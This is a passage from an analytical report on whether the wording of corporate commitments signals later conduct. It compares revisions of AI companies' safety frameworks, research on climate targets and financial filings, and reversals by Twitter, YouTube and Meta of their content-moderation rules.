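Researchers who use this statistic usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On the disclosure question, the models chose the same label as Zhu 76% of the time, but random labelling in the same proportions would have produced roughly 40% agreement. Nearly all disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. Agreement rose to 94% when the only question was whether the company had omitted the change altogether.

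The finding that companies mostly weakened the commitments they changed is better supported than the finding that they often failed to disclose the changes, but neither has been independently checked by a human. Zhu designed the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes, and every other coder was a Claude model. These models may read text in similar ways, so they could agree even when they are wrong. Anthropic also makes Claude, and its two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the rates of non-disclosure. There is no sign that the models' coding favoured Anthropic, but a second study with human coders would be more useful than running the models again.

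### Whether companies hide weakenings more than strengthenings

The claim most relevant to ceremonial commitments is that 70% of weakenings were silent on the strict measure, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Decoupling would predict this pattern.

The difference nearly disappears on the lenient measure, where the figures are 33% and 30%, because companies were about equally likely to omit either kind of change completely. However, they mentioned 37% of weakenings only vaguely, compared with 22% of strengthenings. This matters because a vague mention can give readers the wrong impression. The result therefore depends on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", which is where the coders agreed least.

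One codebook rule makes the result more fragile. If a company writes that it has strengthened a group of safeguards, the codebook counts every strengthening in the group as announced and any weakening as only partly announced. The rule is sensible because the company's statement misinforms readers about the weakening, but it means one sentence can determine the codes of several changes. Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) treats the changes as independent, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. Zhu makes the same objection to such a test when comparing types of changelog.

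A safer approach is to count revisions. In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings. If direction made no difference, we would see this in at least seven revisions about one time in 28. That is suggestive, but some of the seven are very close. In Anthropic's version 3.0, 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings were silent, and there were only four strengthenings. If the fourth had also been silent, strengthenings would have had the higher rate.

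There is also little sign that companies were quietest about the promises that would constrain them most. Of the changes to what had to happen after a bad test result, 53% were silent by the strict measure, compared with 78% of changes to governance. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were concealing their most important retreats, though Zhu did not test the difference and the categories are small.

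### What the rate depends on and what it leaves out

These rates depend on whether changes are counted by promise or by section. Suppose a company rewrites three promises about access to its models and its changelog has one line, "revised access controls". That is three partly announced changes if we count promises, but one if we count sections. Zhu repeated the calculation by section, treating a section as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it. The strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. Counting a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent gave a strict rate of 58%. The promise-level rates are more relevant to someone who relies on a single promise, while the section-level rates better show the general drift of a document.

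Counting also gives every promise the same weight. Microsoft's move to less frequent discussions of its framework counts as much as Anthropic's decision to give up its unilateral pause. The rate doesn't reflect timing either. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard first applied. Because Anthropic published a redline, that revision has a silent rate of zero under Zhu's rules.

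Zhu acknowledges that the treatment of redlines is partly circular, because a redline counts as full disclosure by definition. In the redline Zhu traced, 15 marked passages contained five material changes, and Anthropic did not explain the direction of two of them. If Anthropic had published only its two written summaries, those two changes would have counted as silent on the strict measure. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, which would deal with this problem.

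Above all, the rate measures how visible a change is to someone who reads the company's explanation. A company could announce every revision while ignoring its framework, or follow the framework closely but write bad changelogs. The disputed releases by xAI and OpenAI, for example, would not affect the rate. The rate therefore cannot separate ceremonial commitments from ones that constrain the company without evidence about what the company did.

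### Scoring each version instead

Another way to measure change is to grade each version against a fixed standard and see whether the grade falls. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave lower marks for discretionary language such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere's framework to 34% for version 2.2 of Anthropic's.

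Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. By August, it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but changed this to "may". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

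The February draft was less firm than this suggests. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that "under this draft risk management framework", its model Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to certain dangerous requests. "Would" describes what a future policy might require, and it is not on Zhu's ladder. In the final August version, xAI (2025) referred to procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. This can be read as xAI retreating from a promise or as declining to make one it had only sketched, but the loss of outside testing is harder to excuse.

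Counting edits would not reveal another detail that Stelling and colleagues report. The February draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the ones for cybersecurity, and the August version no longer included them. Because the February document was a draft, xAI could argue that it had never adopted those thresholds. Still, critics of these frameworks would predict that a company would remove a limit soon after its product exceeded it.

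Google DeepMind lost marks in several areas for version 3.0 of its framework. It had previously named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, but now mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". It had promised that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated", but now wrote that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors were already creating.

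These examples are accurate, but they are only a selection of the changes. In the same revision, Zhu counted 17 Google DeepMind commitments that were weakened or removed, seven that were strengthened and eight that were new. In xAI's August version, 17 were weakened or removed, ten were strengthened and seven were new. By Zhu's count, both companies weakened or removed more existing commitments than they strengthened. That fits the examples from Stelling and colleagues, who did not count changes in each direction. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because Zhu used several of those examples to calibrate the codebook.

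Grades have problems too. Stelling and colleagues judged whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that was set much too high. They concede that reasonable people would sometimes give different marks, and they published their reasoning so that others could disagree. The choice of standard also affects the ranking. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it also considered evidence beyond the frameworks. A grade goes out of date when the company rewrites its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

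### Logging edits as they happen

Both studies compare official versions, so they can miss changes made between those versions. Automated trackers check pages much more often. Open Terms Archive, for example, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025.

Frequent checking picks up many changes that are not policy revisions. In July 2026, the tracker ConductAtlas logged a change to a governance document that OpenAI publishes alongside its Preparedness Framework. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the title had disappeared from the opening line and a loading indicator had appeared. ConductAtlas had recorded another change to the document two days earlier, but withdrew that record in October after finding that its own software had created the difference by treating parts of the web page as policy text. Until then,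 a count of the log's entries would have included a revision that OpenAI never made.

The Midas Project's Watchtower adds human judgment. Its staff log both announced and unannounced edits, track apparent violations, and publish longer analyses of those violations, as Gallagher describes. This lets them connect a sentence in a policy with a particular release, which neither Zhu's rate nor a set of grades can do. Zhu points out that the Watchtower has no defined measure and no test of whether different people would log the same things. It is useful for finding cases, but we cannot use it to estimate how often companies weaken their promises, because it does not count the promises they kept.

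In early 2025, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its online transparency hub, a page outside any safety framework. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that these included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic left up other commitments from the same period, on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. To find out whether it did, someone would have to check whether Anthropic kept sharing the information and doing the research.

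## Whether the wording of company reports predicts conduct

We cannot tell from a deletion whether the company also stopped doing what it had promised. Researchers who study climate pledges and financial reports can often check this, because thousands of companies publish their emissions and earnings as well as their promises. They have found several features of wording that are correlated with later conduct, but most of the correlations are weak, and few can easily be applied to a dozen AI developers.

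### Climate targets that companies stopped mentioning

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 companies with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, the largest collector of corporate climate disclosures. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

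By their own reports, 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on an unmet target before the final results were due, although they kept answering the rest of the survey. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements for that year. It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

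Companies that dropped a target often kept disclosing their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could check the outcomes of dropped targets for total emissions. They found that 63% of the companies with such targets would have missed them. If we assume this share applies to all 320 companies, we can estimate how often companies went quiet about targets they had met and how often they did so about targets they had missed. Nobody can yet make these estimates for AI commitments.

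| | Reported the outcome | Stopped mentioning the target | Share that stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met the target | 633 | 118 | 16% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 202 | 70% |

On these figures, 28% of all the companies missed their targets, compared with 63% of those that stopped reporting on them. A target's disappearance is therefore evidence of failure, but treating it as proof would be wrong for more than a third of the companies that stopped reporting. Jiang and colleagues suspect that some of these companies quietly removed a target they were going to miss, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

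The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. News organisations covered three of the 88 failures and none of the targets that disappeared. On average, missing a target had no detectable effect on a company's share price, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, even though announcing the target had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings.

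The three companies whose failures were reported in the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them. Around the time of the articles, FedEx's shares fell about 4% and Kraft Heinz's about 6%, after adjusting for market movements. Two share prices are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues reasonably worry that outsiders punish companies for being honest about failing. Critics of AI companies could do the same to Anthropic, because its redlines make its retreats the easiest to find.

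Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it. We would also expect an AI company to rewrite a commitment under pressure. But these countries differ from others in many other ways. The study's other main weaknesses are that companies chose whether to set a target and reported their own success.

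### Measures that managers drop and reports they rewrite

Managers treat financial results in a similar way. *Moving Targets* (Cohen and Nguyen, 2024) used transcripts of US companies' calls with investors from 2006 to 2020 and found that managers choose which measures to talk about so that they meet their own targets. For example, a retailer whose sales at established stores have grown for 16 quarters in a row will mention that growth constantly, then talk about other measures when it stops.

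Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Alpha*, applied a language model to the same idea. They calculated what share of the measures a company had discussed a year earlier was now missing:

Moving targets score = measures that have gone missing ÷ all measures discussed a year earlier

The score is the share of last year's measures that a company no longer discusses, so a company that has dropped five of 20 scores 25%. One model extracted the measures and another matched different names for the same measure, such as "sales growth" and "revenue increase". The sample was the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, from 2010 to 2024. Shares in the highest-scoring fifth of companies returned 0.52 percentage points a month less than shares in the lowest-scoring fifth, after adjustment for five standard influences on returns. An older method that matched keywords found a gap of only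 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This result is less solid than it looks. When Choi and colleagues instead tested whether a company's score predicted its return the next month, they found no significant relationship. They had also chosen the cut-offs for matching measures partly by how well the results predicted returns, which tends to overstate how well a method works.

Managers may also switch to goals that outsiders cannot easily measure. In *Stakeholder Value*, Flugum and Souther found that companies were more likely to talk about serving employees, customers and other stakeholders after falling short of earnings expectations, and the pattern was clearest among those that had narrowly missed. An AI company that replaces a numerical threshold with a description may be doing something similar, although a description can also be the more honest choice if the number had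 little meaning.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), the largest study of rewriting, covers the mandatory annual and quarterly reports that US public companies filed between 1995 and 2014. It compared each report with the same company's report from a year before. Shares in the companies that changed their reports most went on to return 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month less than shares in those that changed them least. For changes to the risk section, the gap was 1.88 points. Large changes also predicted lower earnings and more bankruptcies.

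Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2009, Baxter changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for one of its infusion pumps to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The report also mentioned the US drug regulator 71% more often than the year before. Baxter's share price did not react. Two months later, newspapers reported a regulatory crackdown and then a recall of the pump, and the shares fell by more than 20%.

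Investors could have read the warning but apparently did not compare the two reports. Prices lagged less when more investors had downloaded both years' reports together, which supports this explanation.

Cohen and colleagues measured bad news rather than broken promises, which is the main weakness of their study for judging AI commitments. They also measured how much a text had changed, but not in which direction. One of their four measures, cosine similarity, is based on how often each word appears in two texts. It is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the texts share no words. The score can be badly misleading about an edit to a commitment, as these invented examples show.

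| New wording of "We will test every model before release" | Similarity | Did the commitment weaken? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We may test every model before release" | 0.86 | Yes |
| "Before release we will test all models" | 0.71 | No |

Such errors partly cancel out across thousands of companies, and the direction of a change in financial reports is fairly predictable. Cohen and colleagues classified 86% of the changes as negative in tone. They suggest this is partly because shareholders who sue usually complain that a company left out bad news, so companies have a strong reason to add it. The minority of positive changes predicted higher returns. Companies have much less reason to add bad news to voluntary AI frameworks.

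Companies also keep some wording in their financial reports out of habit. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits revised their cautionary language more, but did not remove it when the risk fell. A sentence in an AI framework could similarly outlast the reason for including it.

### Vague commitments

Reading thousands of company reports to find vague promises takes a long time, so Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, trained a language model called ClimateBERT to do it. They studied companies that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), a set of voluntary recommendations on reporting climate risks. They concluded that this support was mostly "cheap talk" and that the companies mainly chose to report risks that were not material.

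The same team then built an index of vagueness, which Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, applied to the annual reports of large companies around the world:

Cheap talk index = paragraphs with a non-specific commitment ÷ all paragraphs with a commitment

A report with 40 commitment paragraphs, 30 of them vague, scores 75% on the index. In the working version of their study, which covered 14,584 reports from 2010 to 2020, Bingler and colleagues found that the index was about four to six percentage points lower at companies that Climate Action 100+, an investor group, was pressing to cut emissions. It was three to eight points higher at companies that supported the TCFD. Reports from companies that had joined a scheme for independently checking their climate targets were neither more nor less vague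 than others.

The link with emissions is less consistent. Over the whole period, companies with vaguer reports did not increase their emissions faster. From 2017 to 2020 they did, counting the emissions of their suppliers and customers. For emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, the result was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Even the strongest version, which also controlled for country, sector and year, explained only about 7% of the variation in emissions growth. The researchers compared each year's index with emissions growth in the same year, so they did not strictly test whether vague wording predicts later growth.

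Other research has found that climate talk can predict emissions cuts. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022, revised March 2026) covers 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024. It measures how much managers discussed the climate on calls with investors, beyond what we would expect from the company's characteristics. Companies whose managers talked more tended to cut emissions afterwards, and the link was strongest for unscripted answers to questions. In industries such as energy, where cuts are difficult, the cuts came after a longer delay.

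This does not contradict Bingler and colleagues, who measured how vague commitments were, not how much managers said. But the signal may not last. In a 2024 version of the paper, Dzieliński and colleagues reported that after the 2015 Paris Agreement, only unscripted answers still predicted changes in emissions. They inferred that climate talk had become routine in prepared remarks. They also found no predictive link in the United States, where most leading AI developers are based.

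In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) ran the ClimateBERT models on one recent report from each of 828 US companies. They found further evidence of routine wording, with strikingly similar disclosure styles across sectors and company sizes. Larger companies and heavier emitters made slightly more commitments, but a company's tone had little connection with whether it set numerical targets. Because they used only one report per company, they could not test whether wording predicted later conduct. Their description of the method also appears to swap the labels for net-zero pledges and ordinary reduction targets, so their findings about either kind of target need checking.

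A promise may be vague because the future is uncertain. Majzoubi, Murray and Mayew (2026), in *Shaping expectations, losing flexibility*, used language models to find 74,017 promises by chief executives in more than 69,000 calls with investors between 2010 and 2022. In uncertain conditions, chief executives gave fewer details and looser deadlines, which kept their options open. They also had reason to be careful, because those who failed to deliver were significantly more likely to lose their jobs. AI developers are very uncertain about what their next models will be able to do, so we should expect some vagueness even from a developer that means to keep its word.

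### The grammar of companies that follow through

The way managers build their sentences may also indicate whether a company keeps its promises. *The Grammar of Decoupling* (Crilly, Hansen and Zollo, 2016) analysed 261 interviews from a field study of 12 multinationals and their stakeholders. Companies that carried out their sustainability policies made much the same points as companies that did not, but in more complex language. Specialists could detect the difference, but generalists and people with a conflict of interest could not.

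Crilly writes in *Weasel words* that companies that do not follow through on their promises favour "and", as in "We will do well for shareholders and for the planet". Companies that do follow through are more likely to use words such as "if", "not" and "never", which mark the limits of a promise and admit conflicts between goals. Crilly also counts heavy use of "we", the future tense and excessive certainty as warning signs.

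An obvious weakness is that the 261 interviews cover only 12 companies. *Encoding responsibility*, a master's thesis (Venegoni, 2017), used a larger sample of 1,257 letters by chief executives of 234 companies. Words that mark limits were associated with better environmental ratings, as Crilly and colleagues would predict, but the supposedly suspicious joining words were associated with better social ratings. The ratings came from Asset4. According to Jiang and colleagues, its environmental scores rose when companies announced climate targets and did not fall when companies missed them. Venegoni may therefore have been comparing the letters partly with companies' other statements rather than with their conduct.

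Zhu's and Crilly's methods can also disagree about the wording of AI frameworks. "We will test every model" ranks at the top of Zhu's scale of obligation, but its future tense and certainty would be grounds for suspicion under Crilly's. When Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise about dangerous models with one that depends on its rivals, it weakened the commitment by Zhu's method, but the new version would look more sincere by Crilly's.

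Both could be right, because a company may replace a strong promise it was not going to keep with a weak one that it will. But an "if" in a framework is weak evidence of sincerity. Crilly and colleagues studied interviews, where grammar may reveal how a manager thinks about a problem. Several people usually edit a policy document, often including lawyers, who add conditions to limit the company's obligations.

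### What language models can do so far

Majzoubi and colleagues have shown that language models can collect promises on a scale that no team of readers could match, but someone still has to check whether companies kept them. *ESGPT* (2026) presents a language model for reading sustainability reports. In one task, the model classifies promises by when someone could verify them: already, in less than two years, in two to five years, or later. A watchdog could use these classifications to schedule its checks.

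The models also make mistakes when they read. According to LeCompte, who reviews investment research, Grieser, Cookson and colleagues studied how four widely used models omitted and invented material when summarising risk disclosures and investor calls from S&P 500 companies. Either error could seriously mislead someone tracking commitments. For example, an omission by the model would look like a deletion by the company.

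### Which features are informative

The table sets out the main findings, with the nearest equivalent in an AI company's documents.

| Feature | What it went with | Nearest AI equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dated target disappears | A miss in 63% of the cases that researchers could check | A dated safety goal that is missing from the next update |
| Managers stop discussing a measure | Lower share returns in one of two tests | A test result that the company used to publish for each model |
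| A company rewrites its account of risks | Lower share returns | Changes between successive risk reports |
| Commitments are vague | Faster growth in total emissions from 2017 to 2020, but not over the whole decade | A promise of "appropriate" safeguards |
| Managers discuss the subject without a script | Later cuts in emissions | Executives' answers to detailed questions |
| Sentences mark limits and exceptions | Following through, in 12 companies; mixed results in a larger sample | Stated exceptions to a rule |
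| The company supports a voluntary reporting standard | Vaguer commitments | Signing a joint pledge |
| The target is ambitious | No link with failure | A demanding threshold |

The table omits dates and numbers because none of these studies shows that they make a company more likely to keep a promise. Every target in Jiang and colleagues' sample had a percentage and a deadline, and 39% still ended in failure or silence. But outsiders could use the numbers to calculate the result after the company had stopped talking about it. This is a good reason to prefer precise commitments, even if precision is weak evidence of the company's intentions.

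### From thousands of companies to a dozen

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in share returns of about half a percentage point a month. An individual share can easily move ten times as much for unrelated reasons, so researchers can detect the gap only by averaging over many companies. Zhu's 710 commitments came from only seven AI developers, and one executive's decision can change dozens of them at once, so they provide much less evidence than 710 independent commitments would.

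Even a perfect match between wording and conduct in the available AI cases would be weak evidence. Suppose everyone agreed about what happened in six cases when an AI commitment came due, and that the company had kept its promise in three. A feature of the wording that appeared in three of the six cases at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in exactly the three where the promise was kept. If we tried five such features, we would have a 23% chance of at least one perfect match.

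People disagree about whether AI companies have kept their commitments. Carbon emissions are measured in the same unit for every company, but whether OpenAI kept its rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how one reads a table. Outsiders can check some AI commitments, such as Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Researchers could start with these, but most of them are easy to keep, and a feature that predicts whether a company publishes its reports on time may not predict whether it will delay a product.

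Disappearance is the most promising feature to apply to AI commitments, but it works best for promises with a date. Jiang and colleagues knew when each company should have announced its result. Most of the important AI commitments have a trigger instead, so there is no set day when silence becomes suspicious. The 63% figure can't be applied to AI commitments either, because it depends on how often companies drop promises they have kept, which is probably common when a company rewrites its whole framework. Anthropic changed or dropped most of its commitments in version 3.0, so the loss of any one of them is weak evidence about that commitment.

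Companies can also learn which features outsiders look for. Bingler and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Cao and co-authors, who showed that companies adjust their wording because they expect algorithms to read their reports. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which uses language models to score climate disclosures, predicts that companies will soon use them to greenwash. AI developers have the best language models and could use them to remove every warning sign on Crilly's list in seconds.

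Some features are harder to fake than others. A company can add "if" and "not" to a policy without risk, but adding a date and a number lets outsiders check whether it kept its word. A developer that promises to publish the results of a named test by 1 March takes a small risk, whether or not a person wrote the sentence. Unscripted answers are also harder to polish than documents, which may be why they still predicted cuts in emissions after prepared remarks no longer did.

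The methods of *Lazy Prices* may suit AI companies' financial filings better than their safety frameworks. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing already discusses its threshold for automated AI research, and investors can sue over misleading omissions from such documents. If the listing goes ahead, Anthropic will have to file annual reports, and anyone will be able to compare each year's description of the risks with the previous year's. One company's filings would be far too few for a statistical test, but as the Baxter case shows, a careful reader can sometimes find a useful warning in a few added words.

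## Whether platform policy texts gave warning of reversals

Social media companies wrote voluntary rules against harmful posts, revised them often, and between 2022 and 2025 abandoned several of the best known. Those rules resemble AI companies' policies more closely than climate pledges do. Outsiders can date many of the edits to within a day or so and compare them with staff cuts, changes in enforcement and public announcements. If the wording of platform rules usually softened before a company reversed them, readers of AI frameworks could hope for similar warning.

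### Two rules that Twitter dropped

Twitter began labelling misleading posts about COVID-19 in May 2020, according to CBS News' *Twitter stops enforcing its COVID misinformation policy*. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and promised on 27 October, in a post that Truth or Fiction quotes, that Twitter would not become "a free-for-all hellscape". The company then dismissed more than half its employees, including content moderation staff, according to DW's *Twitter rolls back policy barring COVID misinformation* (2022).

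Twitter said it stopped enforcing the COVID-19 rule on 23 November, less than four weeks after Musk's promise. It made no formal announcement. On the evening of 28 November, users noticed a new sentence on the policy page saying that Twitter "is no longer enforcing" the policy. Truth or Fiction found that one of the company's COVID-19 pages, as archived on 26 November, did not yet have the sentence. If the company's date is right, the text changed at least three days after enforcement stopped.

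Twitter also left old wording in place below the notice. TheWrap pointed out that the policy page still stated the company's original aims. The notice appears, too, at the top of Twitter's *Updating our approach to misleading information*, the 2020 post that introduced the labels. A redline of that post would show one added sentence and no deletions, although the company had abandoned the whole policy.

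The wording of Twitter's COVID misinformation policy gave no hint that it would end in November 2022, though readers could have guessed that a rule written for a pandemic would not last forever. The company's new owner and the staff dismissals were much better clues. Twitter's notice gave no reason for the change. One supporter of the change, quoted in GBH's *Twitter will no longer enforce its COVID misinformation policy* (2022), complained that the company had used the policy to silence people around the world.

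The next deletion, Twitter's, was even easier to miss. PBS's *Twitter quietly removes policy against deadnaming transgender people* (2023) explains that in 2018 Twitter had banned deliberate misgendering and *deadnaming* (using a transgender person's name from before they transitioned). The advocacy organisation GLAAD (2023) reproduced the clause, which followed a general ban on slurs and dehumanizing content: "This includes targeted misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals."

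Archived copies of the policy contain that sentence on 7 April 2023 but not on 8 April. Boing Boing's *Twitter quietly removes transgender protections from its hateful conduct policy* (2023) notes that on 7 April Twitter announced an edit to a different policy, on abuse and harassment. Twitter did not explain the deletion. According to Engadget's *Twitter quietly reversed its policies to allow for intentional deadnaming and misgendering*, the page showed only that Twitter had last updated it in "April 2023". GLAAD condemned the change on 18 April, ten days after the sentence disappeared.

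In this case the text changed before most people knew about the reversal, but it gave no advance warning, because the full prohibition was still there the day before. The general ban remained, so Twitter could still have acted against deadnaming, but the deletion would count as material under Zhu's rule for lists. On 17 April Twitter also said it would only put warning labels on some posts that potentially broke its hateful conduct rules, which weakened enforcement of the remaining rules.

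### YouTube's rule on past elections

YouTube was much more open about its reversal. In December 2020 it began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud, errors or glitches in past US presidential elections. *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* announced on 2 June 2023 that YouTube would stop removing such videos the same day. The post made clear which rule had changed, how it had changed, and which related rules remained.

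YouTube argued that the removals curbed some misinformation but might also suppress political speech, without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. This is a reasonable concern about a rule that was more than two years old, particularly with another election campaign under way. But when Axios asked how the company had reached this conclusion, a spokesperson referred the reporter back to the company's statement (*Scoop*, 2023), so outsiders could not check the reasoning.

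YouTube had removed tens of thousands of videos under the rule, so it was clearly not ceremonial, even though the company later deleted it.

YouTube took longer to undo the penalties than the rule. According to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, it did not say it would readmit creators banned for breaking its COVID-19 and election policies until September 2025. For more than two years, someone could therefore remain banned for saying things that the published rules now allowed.

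### Meta's changes of January 2025

Meta had paid outside organisations to check posts on its platforms, and it reduced the reach of posts they judged false. On 7 January 2025 it announced it was ending this programme in the United States. The same day, CNN (2025) reported that Meta had updated its misinformation policy to match.

There were signs that Meta was losing enthusiasm for fact-checking. Before the 2024 elections, NDTV reported that Facebook was altering its fact-checking controls amid layoffs, cost-cutting and pressure from right-wing groups. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the company would stop limiting the reach of posts still awaiting a fact-checker's verdict. This gave false stories time to spread, and Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes it as, in hindsight, the first step towards ending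 the programme. These signs came from product changes and an executive's statement, so someone who tracked only the written rules could easily have missed them.

Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules on 7 January. Zuckerberg had said that the company would remove restrictions on "topics like immigration and gender", which indicated the direction of the change but not the details. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, listed the details using Open Terms Archive's record. Meta deleted bans on calling women household objects, comparing groups of people to filth or disease, and calling for the expulsion of certain groups. It also explicitly allowed users to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation.

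Meta also deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every mention of the offline violence it might cause. Zhu's method counts only commitments, so it would leave out these edits, even though they are some of the clearest evidence that the company had changed its mind about what the rules were for.

Meta's announcement misled at least one expert reader, the digital rights group EFF. EFF at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation made many mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ+ content. Two days later, after seeing the new rules, EFF wrote that it had been wrong to base its response on "essentially a marketing video".

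Even the new rules were less specific than Meta's instructions to its moderators. Leaked training materials listed "I'm a proud racist" among the statements users could now post, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025). Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reports that moderators and other safety staff began to learn what the changes meant in practice on 9 January, two days after the announcement.

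Meta said it wanted fewer mistakes and more free expression, and Zuckerberg cited "recent elections" as a catalyst (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, said that his past threats against Zuckerberg were "probably" a cause, but he had an interest in taking the credit, so this is weak evidence of Meta's motives. The complaint about mistakes is well founded, as EFF's first response shows, but it is a better reason to restrain automated filters than to permit particular insults. Political change, which Zuckerberg acknowledged as a factor, better explains those permissions.

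### What changed first

| Reversal | Staff and enforcement | Published rule | Announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter on COVID-19 | Mass dismissals, then an end to enforcement on 23 November 2022 | Notice added after 26 November; old wording left in place | No formal announcement |
| Twitter on deadnaming | Mass dismissals months earlier; softer enforcement announced on 17 April 2023 | Sentence gone by 8 April 2023 | None |
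| YouTube on past elections | Removals ended on 2 June 2023; return of banned creators announced in September 2025 | Changed on 2 June 2023 | Same day, in detail |
| Meta on fact-checking | Limits on posts awaiting a verdict had already ended | Updated on 7 January 2025 | Same day |
| Meta on hate speech | Moderators began to learn the details on 9 January 2025 | Rewritten on 7 January 2025 | Same day, in general terms |

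The policy texts gave no useful warning in any of these cases. Archived copies of Twitter's two rules show them still unqualified a few days, or one day, before users could see the change. YouTube and Meta edited their rules when they announced their decisions.

For two of the rules, the subject matter was a clue that they might be reversed. Twitter wrote one for a pandemic and YouTube wrote the other after a disputed election, and each lasted about thirty months. We might expect a company to reconsider a rule when the event that prompted it has receded. But this would not have helped predict the reversal of the deadnaming clause, which lasted nearly five years and did not depend on any event.

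Staff cuts and changes of leadership came before the policy edits, but they are imprecise warning signs. After YouTube's reversal, PolitiFact reviewed the election misinformation policies of YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta. It found that most had not changed since the 2022 midterm elections, although enforcement was inconsistent and layoffs had hindered fact-checking. Treating layoffs as a sign that a company would delete its rules would therefore have produced many false alarms, but the rules alone would not have shown the decline in enforcement.

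A reversal by one company may also warn of reversals by others. Experts told PolitiFact that YouTube's decision, together with the layoffs at other companies, suggested a broader retreat from policing misinformation. Meta's announcement about eighteen months later proved them right. However, I chose these five reversals because they happened, so they cannot show how often such warnings are false.

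### Rules that survived

When YouTube dropped its rule on past elections, it kept its ban on misleading people about when, where or how to vote, or whether they were eligible. Meta still prohibited Holocaust denial and blackface after rewriting its hate speech rules, according to Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules as Zuckerberg Cites ‘Recent Elections’*. Companies may have kept these rules because they believed in them, but outside pressure also makes some rules harder to drop.

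Criminal law is the strongest pressure. Every major platform bans images of child sexual abuse, and US law makes it a crime to possess or distribute them. Platforms must also report these images when they find them, and their broad legal immunity for what users post does not cover federal crimes. These legal duties would remain even if a company deleted its rule.

The law explains the other surviving rules less well. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and several other European countries but not in the United States, so Meta could have limited its ban to the countries that required it. It did something similar with other speech. Schneider points out that Meta now allows several kinds of posts that are illegal in most of Europe, and that it added a link through which European users can request legal removal. European law did not stop Meta from loosening its worldwide rule on those posts.

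Advertisers can object to a policy change, but a company may accept the lost revenue. Twitter relied heavily on advertising but still removed its deadnaming clause, a change that GLAAD warned made the platform less safe for advertisers as well as users. Advertisers would probably object more strongly to Holocaust denial, which may help explain why Meta still bans it, but outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced Meta.

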